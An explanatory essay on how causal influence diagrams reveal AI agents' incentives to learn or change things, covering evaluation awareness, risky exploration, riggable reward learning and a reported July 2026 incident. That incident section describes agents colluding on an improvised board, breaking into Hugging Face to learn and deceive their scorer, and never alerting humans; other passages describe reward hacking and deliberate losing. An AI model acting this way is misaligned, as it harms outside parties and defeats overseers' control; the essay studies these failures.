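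Some things are useful for an agent to know even though changing them would not help. The 2019 paper describes a system that recommends how much a person should eat, using step counts from a fitness tracker. Dirty gym clothes would be useful evidence that the person has exercised, particularly if they don't wear the tracker in the gym, but dirtying the clothes would not make anyone fitter. Changing something can also be useful when knowing about it is not. If the system already knows exactly how the tracker works, it has nothing to learn from facts about the tracker's designer, but a more skilful designer would have produced a better tracker.

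### Paying for the true outcome

Now suppose that the agent's payoff depends only on the quality of the finished release. In the diagram, the arrow from the supervisor's view to the payoff disappears, and an arrow from quality to the payoff replaces it. The checklist's only route to the payoff, apart from the agent's own decision, is now

checklist → supervisor's view ← quality → payoff.

The supervisor's view is a collider, and when the agent does its work, it knows neither that view nor anything that depends on it. The path is therefore closed, and knowing the checklist has no value to the agent. In the example with two modules, if each working module gives the agent 50, the agent gets 50 whichever module it fixes and whichever one the supervisor inspects.

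| Variable | Supervisor's approval sets the payoff | Quality sets the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the original release | Could gain from knowing | Could gain from knowing |
| Audit result | Could gain from knowing | Could gain from knowing |
| Supervisor's checklist | Could gain from knowing | No gain |
| Quality of the finished release | Could gain from changing | Could gain from changing |
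| Supervisor's view of the release | Could gain from changing | No gain |

The new payoff also changes what the agent could gain by tampering with the audit. Suppose the supervisor receives a copy. If the payoff depends on the supervisor's approval, the agent could gain by making the audit look clean, because the copy can influence that approval. But if the payoff depends on quality, the audit can affect it only by guiding the agent's own work, so the agent could gain from a more accurate audit, while a falsely clean one would mislead it about what to fix.

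The difficulty is that someone has to measure quality. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same diagrams to study how to train an honest AI system. In its setup, developers cannot base a reward directly on anything they don't observe. A supervisor who can't tell whether a release is sound can reward the agent only for producing one that looks sound, which puts the arrow from the supervisor's view back into the diagram. Waiting to see whether the software fails after launch would help, but only with failures that somebody notices.

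Even correct feedback may not give an agent the intended goal. If the evaluator is always right during training, an agent that reports what it believes gives the same answers as one that predicts what the evaluator will accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that uses only feedback on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an agent that reports what it believes. A designer who draws an arrow from quality to the payoff has described the goal the agent should have, but the trained agent may have a different one.

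Designers can sometimes remove an unwanted incentive without observing the true outcome directly. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for each click, so it could gain by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions wouldn't increase its reward. This works only if the separate model hasn't learned from users whose opinions the system had already changed.

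The 2019 paper analyses another method, which Stuart Armstrong proposed for systems that answer questions about the future. A system rewarded for correct predictions could gain from a self-fulfilling one, such as predicting a bankruptcy that frightens off the company's investors. Armstrong's solution is to toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and sets the reward. The system's answers can therefore influence the world only when its reward is zero. The drawbacks are that some answers go unread and that the method works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

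### How often models consider that they are being tested

For a model under evaluation, the most basic fact about the checklist is whether there is one, that is, whether the task is a test or real. To find out whether a model is considering this, researchers can ask it, but its answer doesn't reveal whether it had the thought while working. They can also have a second model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that counts of such remarks may be unreliable.

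Counts of outputs that state awareness of being tested are often low. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge model scored 3,000 outputs from each of six openly available models on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. For every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no stated awareness of being tested, and most of the rest showed only weak or ambiguous signs.

Examining a model's internal activity can give a higher figure than reading its output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested. The signs appeared only in its internal activity in 6.5% of turns, and only in its output in 0.8%. Because the models and tests differ, the gap between the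 29% and the much lower figures for the open models doesn't measure how much models leave unsaid. But the turn-by-turn figures suggest that reading the output misses most cases, at least for Mythos Preview.

An agent can consider that its task may be a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but that this appeared to affect its behaviour only modestly. Other agents have gone further, including those that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

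Evaluators can try to remove clues that a model is being tested. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models would carry out hazardous tasks as robot controllers. In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. In a diagram, this weakens the path from "this is a test" to the model's decision. The model could still gain from knowing that it was being tested, but it would have less evidence.

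### How far to trust the diagram

The test shows whether an incentive is possible, but not how large it is. If the supervisor in the example inspects a particular module 90% of the time, the checklist is worth 10 instead of 50. If the agent has time to fix both modules, the checklist is worth nothing. The arrows are the same in all three cases. A reviewer can therefore rely on the test to rule out an incentive, but needs numbers or experiments to show that one matters.

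The structure of a problem can at least limit how much the agent might gain from information. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the largest factor by which information could multiply a decision maker's expected payoff, across all nonnegative payoffs. For someone deciding whether to buy a used car that may be good or bad, the factor for a perfect inspection is 2. It is also 2 for the checklist with two modules, where the expected payoff rises from 50 to 100. With ten modules, of which the agent can fix one and the supervisor inspects one, it would be 10. For problems with many decisions, Berker and colleagues prove that checking whether the factor reaches a given level is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The calculation becomes manageable if the agent is never unsure between more than a few situations.

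Experiments are needed to tell whether an incentive changes an agent's behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. For example, a supervisor's approval may determine whether a company keeps using an agent but play no part in how the agent chooses its actions. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that can distinguish incentives that affect behaviour from those that don't. In two versions of its tasks, the agent is allowed to take a certain action, but the action helps with the task in only one of them. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, the incentive is probably affecting its behaviour.

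A wrong diagram can also give a wrong answer. Suppose that the supervisor inspects the parts most likely to be broken. The diagram then needs an arrow from the flaws to the checklist, which opens the path

checklist ← flaws → quality → payoff.

An agent that cares only about quality could now gain from seeing the checklist, because the checklist would show it where to look for flaws. A reviewer who left out the arrow might think the agent wanted the checklist in order to game the inspection.

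The payoff is usually the hardest part to get right. A designer knows what reward the agent received in training, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else, or its goal may still be changing as it learns from people. The 2019 paper also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and that its beliefs match the diagram. When the right diagram is uncertain, the paper recommends repeating the analysis with several plausible ones, which is practical because each test is quick. A conclusion that holds in all of them is more reliable.

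Researchers have begun to develop more systematic ways to draw these diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for building a diagram once the modeller knows the causal structure and which variables matter for their own sake. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring a causal model from an agent's behaviour. If the agent keeps choosing nearly optimally however its environment changes, an observer who knows its payoff can recover an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to it. The theorem doesn't help a reviewer who is unsure of the payoff.

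### Several decisions in a row

Real agents make many decisions, and a later one can make an earlier observation unnecessary. If the agent can read the audit just before it ships, it may not need to read it in the morning. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test to such sequences. The reviewer removes any arrow that leads into a decision and fails the test, then checks the remaining arrows again, since removing one can cause another to fail. The order of removal doesn't affect the result. Observing a chance event can be valuable for a decision exactly when the arrow from that event to the decision remains.

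This version requires the agent to remember the important information from its earlier decisions. Many AI agents do not, because old material drops out of their context or because they hand work to subagents. In an example from Carey and colleagues, an agent sees a coin toss before the first of two decisions and must name the result in the second, when it has forgotten the toss. If it can see its first choice, it can use that choice to record the result and always earn 1. Otherwise it earns 0.5 on average. Agents that forget can therefore gain from information about their own past choices, which has no such value for an agent with perfect memory. Carey and colleagues proved part of what a complete test for forgetful agents would require, but left open whether the best existing test is complete.

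The release diagram also simplifies by treating the supervisor's checklist as a chance event. A real supervisor may choose what to inspect after thinking about what the agent is likely to hide, and the agent may anticipate this. Multi-agent influence diagrams can represent this situation because they assign each decision and payoff to a particular person or system. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces this extension to Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. In such a diagram, the supervisor's inspection is a decision with its own payoff, and what each side gains from knowing or hiding something depends on what the other does.

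## Judging when looking does harm

The value of information measures how much an observation is worth to the decision maker. An agent that weighs this value against the downsides of looking measures both by its own payoff, so it leaves out any harm to people whose losses the payoff doesn't include. It may therefore look even when the harm outweighs the benefit.

Let *V* be the value of the information to the agent, *b* its benefit to everyone else, *c* the agent's own cost of looking and *h* the harm to others. The agent looks when *V* > *c*. Looking does more harm than good when *V* + *b* < *c* + *h*. Both are true when

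*c* < *V* < *c* + *h* − *b*.

Suppose the agent in the release example can try out the new version on customers' live accounts. This test always reveals whether the release is sound, which is worth 60 to the agent, and it uses computing time worth 5. It also has a one-in-ten chance of freezing customers' payments, a loss of 2,000 to them, so the expected harm is 200. The agent runs the test because 60 is more than 5, although the test leaves the agent and the customers 145 worse off in total. It even prefers the test to the audit, which is worth 40 and harms nobody. Reading the audit first wouldn't solve the problem, because the live test would still be worth about 16 after a clean audit and 33 after a flag.

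The agent would read the audit and stop there if its payoff included the customers' losses. A designer can include those losses if someone can estimate them in advance. They are hardest to estimate for unfamiliar actions, which are also the ones an agent can learn the most from.

### Agents that seek knowledge for its own sake

The gap is widest for an agent whose only goal is to gain knowledge. Laurent Orseau introduced these knowledge-seeking agents in 2011 as idealised learners that explore their environment instead of collecting rewards. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines two versions. Both start with a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Let *w*ₖ be the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis *k*, and *p*ₖ(*e*) the probability of observation *e* after a given action if that hypothesis is true. The agent's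 prediction is the weighted average *p*(*e*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*e*).

For a single step, the entropy-seeking agent scores the action by the entropy of this prediction, or how unpredictable the observation is. The information-seeking agent uses the expected information gain about which hypothesis is true:

Σₖ *w*ₖ Σₑ *p*ₖ(*e*) log₂ (*p*ₖ(*e*) / *p*(*e*)).

The second score equals the first minus the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis. BED-LLM makes the same subtraction when it chooses questions.

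The subtraction matters whenever the world contains noise. Suppose an agent can watch a screen that shows random numbers from 1 to 1,024, or press a switch that always opens the same one of two doors. The agent already knows that the numbers are random, but it doesn't know which door the switch opens and considers each equally likely. The next number has an entropy of 10 bits and the result of pressing the switch has 1 bit, so an entropy-seeking agent watches the screen, though it learns nothing there about how the world works. An information-seeking agent scores the screen at 0 bits and the switch at 1 bit, so it presses the switch.

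*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this in a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. One tile next to the starting position produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch it constantly, while the information-seeking agent ignores it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two versions are the same in environments without randomness, so a designer who tests an agent only in such environments won't notice the problem. A real agent with an entropy-seeking goal might spend its time on a server log full of random identifiers.

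An agent that ignores noise can still do harm. In the release example, the live test reveals more than the audit about whether the release is sound, so an information-seeking agent would run the test regardless of how it affected customers' payments.

### Exploring until something breaks

Agents that seek reward have to explore to find out which actions are best. Much of the theory of learning agents assumes that they can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They prove that, under one condition, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every environment will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself.

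The result depends on an exact definition of "optimal". Let *B*ₜ be the best expected future reward that any agent could get from the current position at time *t*, and *U*ₜ the reward this agent can expect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

*B*ₜ − *U*ₜ → 0 with probability 1

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal if nobody could do better from inside the pit, so the definition doesn't require it to have stayed out.

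The condition, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. If it holds, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.

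The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every course of action it keeps getting the chance to try. Suppose it stopped trying one of these after several attempts. There is another possible world that matches the real one in everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring perfect rewards forever. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it would never try again in that world either, and would fall short of the best possible reward. This contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every environment.

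Some of these actions may be dangerous. If each try has at least a probability *ε* of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per try, its chance of survival is about 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to harm to other people, such as the permanent loss of customers' data. An agent that explores this thoroughly will eventually cause the loss, unless it first becomes unable to. The theorem is a reason not to aim for agents that become optimal everywhere, but it gives no timescale for the damage, and nobody has shown that today's language-model agents explore thoroughly enough for it to apply.

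### Exploration thresholds

One response is to let the agent explore only when it has enough to learn. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, explores for a while whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold *ε*ₜ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time. With a suitable schedule, the share of time the agent spends exploring goes to zero, and so does its average shortfall from the best possible reward.

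The theorem still applies here. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that become optimal only on average, and it covers BayesExp. The stronger version covers Inq, an agent whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. Both agents explore less and less over time, but neither permanently rules out a dangerous action.

An agent can avoid this by accepting that it may never learn which action is best. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent values each later reward at 90% of the one before. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability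 that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so an agent that maximises its expected reward stops exploring. It may miss a better reward forever, but it was right to stop given what it knew.

Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it, even though he might have been missing a great deal. He had a reason not to jump because he would have suffered the fall himself. An agent whose reward leaves out other people's losses has no such reason to avoid causing them, so a threshold protects those people only if it takes their losses into account.

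### Asking a mentor first

Another approach is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor whenever it explores. Mentee keeps beliefs about its environment and about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and the more it would learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action that its current beliefs favour.

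Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for Mentee, provided that it gives little weight to the very distant future:

- The probability that it hands over control goes to zero, so it needs less and less of the mentor's time.
- In the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be, and may be higher.

The first guarantee holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount from the mentor, it would keep handing over control, and the total it learned would eventually exceed that initial uncertainty, which is impossible.

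In one test, Mentee moved through a 10 × 10 gridworld where each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and three agents that explored without a mentor. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only about 7% of steps. A mentor can thus help without being good at the task, as long as it knows what to avoid.

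However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and cause a disaster it didn't foresee. The mentor must also be trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues say that if the mentor can recognise every dangerous action in advance, a simple veto is better because it interferes less with the agent's work. They think Mentee is better in complex situations, where some dangerous actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor may never take them, but may also fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes them. In the release example, an engineer who had never thought of testing on live accounts would choose a different test if asked to pick one, but might approve the agent's request to use live accounts.

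### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents did serious harm while trying to learn how their test worked. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

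On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. METR believes they could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the check to disqualify them.

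The agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. One agent with an unusually large budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Hoping to find records of earlier test runs, the agents turned to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They broke into its systems on 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI says in its own technical report on the incident that agents obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

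Many agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and on 20 July connected it with the break-in. It had missed an earlier opportunity on 27 June, when staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using an earlier message board but advised that the test did not need to stop.

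### What the agents were trying to learn

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several apparent motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs in private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
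| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records. OpenAI emphasizes the solutions more, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding answers online. METR's account fits the evidence better, since the agents already had the correct flags and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But the two motives overlap, because records of earlier runs might contain both answers and clues about scoring. METR did not check the classifications in detail, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

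Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. A made-up calculation shows how that hope could be reason enough to attack. Suppose passing is worth 100 to an agent that otherwise expects to fail. If searching has a 3% chance of finding something that lets it pass, the search is worth 3. That justifies the search if it takes only computing time that the agent has no better use for, and if the agent ignores the damage to Hugging Face.

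The agents were right that information about the scorer was valuable, since learning that the second check did not exist would have let them pass at once. Someone at OpenAI could have told them that in a sentence. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did. Some saw no way to reach a human, and others reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. None looked for a way to report, so they might not have reported even if reaching a human had been easier.

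Some agents asked for permission before acting, but they asked the other agents on the message board. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent complied. Yet the agent that vetoed the email had played a central part in the attack. The board could therefore stop a particular action, but it was a poor source of guidance because most of its members were pursuing the same goal and ignoring the same harm.

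The agents usually recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Agents with little left to lose

Many agents also ran experiments that could end their own runs. An agent's expected loss from such an experiment is *qR*, where *q* is the chance that it ruins the run and *R* is what the agent still expects to gain from its task. In a hypothetical example, a 40% risk means an expected loss of 20 for an agent that expects to gain 50, but only 0.4 for one that expects to gain 1. Even slight concern for other agents, or slight pressure from them, could outweigh a loss of 0.4.

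Agents that had almost used up their budgets had little left to gain, and they believed the same was true of the "poisoned" agents. The coordinator assigned some long-running agents to recruit agents with little budget left. Some recruits arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, when it could no longer help them. Others shut down the program they had to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, they could not get the original back.

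In one of these exchanges, an agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent apparently agreed. An agent with a very large budget left also hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, but was persuaded, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

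The agent that first proposed collecting information from the scorer in this way made the opposite choice. It still had something to lose, because it was more than 90% confident that its flag would be accepted. It estimated that a more ambitious version of the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing the task, so it deleted its experiment minutes before submitting.

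The "poisoned" agents feared a check that did not exist. They could have passed with the flags they already had, so *R* was high and they were giving up a great deal by experimenting. Because they were wrong about the scorer, they thought they had almost nothing to lose.

In the experiments, a group could also tolerate losses that would stop a single agent. On 9 July, one agent tested whether it could force its computing environment to reset. It promised to report back but never did, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for one agent, whose destruction ends its learning. In this case, about a thousand other agents could use the result after the first agent's run ended.

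The agents often counted *b*, the benefit to others, but only for other agents on the board, and they mostly disregarded *h*, the harm to people outside it. Cooperation made the problem worse, because a discovery that could help hundreds of agents justified much more searching than one that could help only its discoverer. OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training in which models learned to work together through an official tool, and that further training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

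### How much the impossible tasks explain

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their number, they came up about 47 times as often as the rest.

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks, or at least extremely hard ones, drew agents to the board. An agent that can't succeed as intended loses little by trying something else, and the longer it keeps trying, the more likely it is to find a way around the rules. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

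An impossible task doesn't fully explain why an agent breaks rules, since the agent could instead report that the task is impossible. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting its environment in unintended ways, and that such probing became more common as training went on. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. An impossible task thus gave an agent a reason to look for another way, and its training had taught it that forbidden ways could earn rewards.

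OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. But "rare" is hard to accept, because agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, after one needed a file it couldn't reach and asked others to upload it. METR adds that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards during incidents.

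Fixing the impossible tasks would therefore help but wouldn't be enough. In a preliminary test after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that normally accompany its products, which tell agents to stay within bounds. The agents' tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, clear limits on where an agent may look can greatly reduce break-ins, even when the agent has a strong reason to look elsewhere.

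### How far to trust the investigation

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could examine and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They acknowledge taking care not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but stand by their findings. Their account of 7 to 13 July can therefore be accurate but omit the most important causes.

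The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. The most useful experiment would have been to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still joined the board. Without that experiment, the evidence on impossible tasks comes from comparing agents within one incident.

The records are fairly complete. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it could have exaggerated how many agents took part. When the investigators raised limitations like this, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that well over 95% of the activity on the main board came from agents in their data. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, but the cases they found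 were small tests. The counts of agents and messages are therefore much more reliable than the account of motives.

A more serious weakness is that much of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have it read transcripts that were often millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators say that people could not have read so much in the time available, and that they checked as much as they could by hand. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model, but are not confident that they would have. Its errors probably made the agents look better than they were, so the report may understate the agents'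 deception.

### Smaller harms to outsiders

An agent can also harm outsiders without a large group or a break-in. Suppose an agent wants to learn how a city's website handles reports, so it fills in a form about a gas leak that doesn't exist. This takes the agent almost no effort, but someone may have to go out and look for the leak. Such harms are easy to overlook because each one is small and the people affected may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

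A company testing agents can cut off their access to the live internet. This removes the risk to outside websites without requiring the agents to estimate the harm or care about it. But it works only if the barrier holds, and OpenAI had intended to keep its ExploitGym agents off the internet.

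## Checking whether the agent's questions shape its goal

Good's theorem, that free information cannot lower an agent's expected payoff, assumes that the agent's goal is fixed. Many designers instead let an agent learn its goal from people, because a goal written in advance often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. But an agent that acts while it is still learning its goal may gain by steering the learning towards an easier one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns a reward when the user enters the right one. The algorithm can earn that reward by telling the user the password.

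### A child asks for career advice

Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child's goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every way events could turn out. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker function *R*ᴮ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function *R*ᴰ gives 1. The child can ask only one parent, treats the answer as final, and wants the highest expected reward under whichever function the answer selects.

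| What the child knows beforehand | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Their answers are independent | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 |

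If the parents agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change, and the agent's questions only reveal those facts. In a causal influence diagram, no path of arrows would lead from the agent's choices to its goal.

If the answers are independent, the child still cannot make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the world determines the right career. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Whichever parent the child asks, the child becomes certain that parent's answer is right. The two answers cannot both be true of the same world, so the process is influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues still call it unriggable, because the child cannot push the outcome in either direction on average.

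If the child knows that the parents disagree, the process is riggable. The child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and so isn't really learning anything.

### The condition for an unriggable process

A policy, *π*, is a rule for choosing actions. Let *g* be everything that has happened so far and *h* a complete history, from the agent's first action to its last. A process is unriggable if, for every *g*, the sum

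Σₕ *P*(*h* | *g*, *π*) *e*(*h*), where *e*(*h*) = Σᵣ *P*(*R*ᵣ | *h*) *R*ᵣ,

is the same for every policy *π*. Here *e*(*h*) is the average of the possible reward functions *R*ᵣ, weighted by how likely each is after history *h*. In words, the expected goal does not depend on the agent's policy. In the first two rows of the table, the expected goal is ½*R*ᴮ + ½*R*ᴰ whichever parent the child asks. In the last row it is *R*ᴮ or *R*ᴰ, depending on the parent.

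The condition must hold at every point the agent could reach, because a process that looks fair at the start can become riggable once the agent knows more. Suppose the parents' answers are independent, but the child overhears what the father would say before deciding whom to ask. The child asks the father if he would say "banker", which gives 10, and asks the mother if he would say "doctor", which gives 5.5 on average. The child therefore expects 7.75, which is 2.25 more than without eavesdropping, even though eavesdropping helps only with choosing whom to ask. An AI agent that can read its colleagues' old messages may be in the same position.

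### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. On heads, it plays white and its goal is for white to win. On tails, it plays black and its goal is to stop white from winning. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two goals without swapping the sides.

The chance that the agent will want white to win is 1/2 whether or not it swaps the goals, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent wants its own side to lose. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and deliberately loses. Unriggability fixes how likely each goal is overall, but not which goal goes with which situation.

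Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goal after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

The constructed goals can be strange, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. With independent parents, the goal in the world where both would say "banker" is 1½*R*ᴮ − ½*R*ᴰ, which penalises success as a doctor. In a world where they would disagree, the goal is an equal mixture of the two careers. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees, so the child's expected goal is the average of these two, which is *R*ᴮ, as it should be. The same construction gives the chess agent goals that nobody can influence, but the agent still deliberately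 loses its games.

An agent with a riggable process may also do something that is worse by every goal it could learn. Suppose the child knows the parents disagree, and asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because the reward is then 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice if it acts optimally. They also prove that every riggable process would lead to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

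### Robots that avoid the question

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated robots on a version of the parent example. The robot starts with money one step to its north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and the robot loses 0.1 each turn. A robot that asks neither parent gives the two goals equal weight.

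The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard robot with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and trained each one 1,000 times.

| Parents' answers | What the standard robot learned to do | Its reward by its own goal | Its reward by the mother's goal | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
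| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagreed, the standard robot already knew what the mother would say, but its goal changed only after it heard her answer. It therefore made a pointless trip to ask her, while the counterfactual robot went straight to the money.

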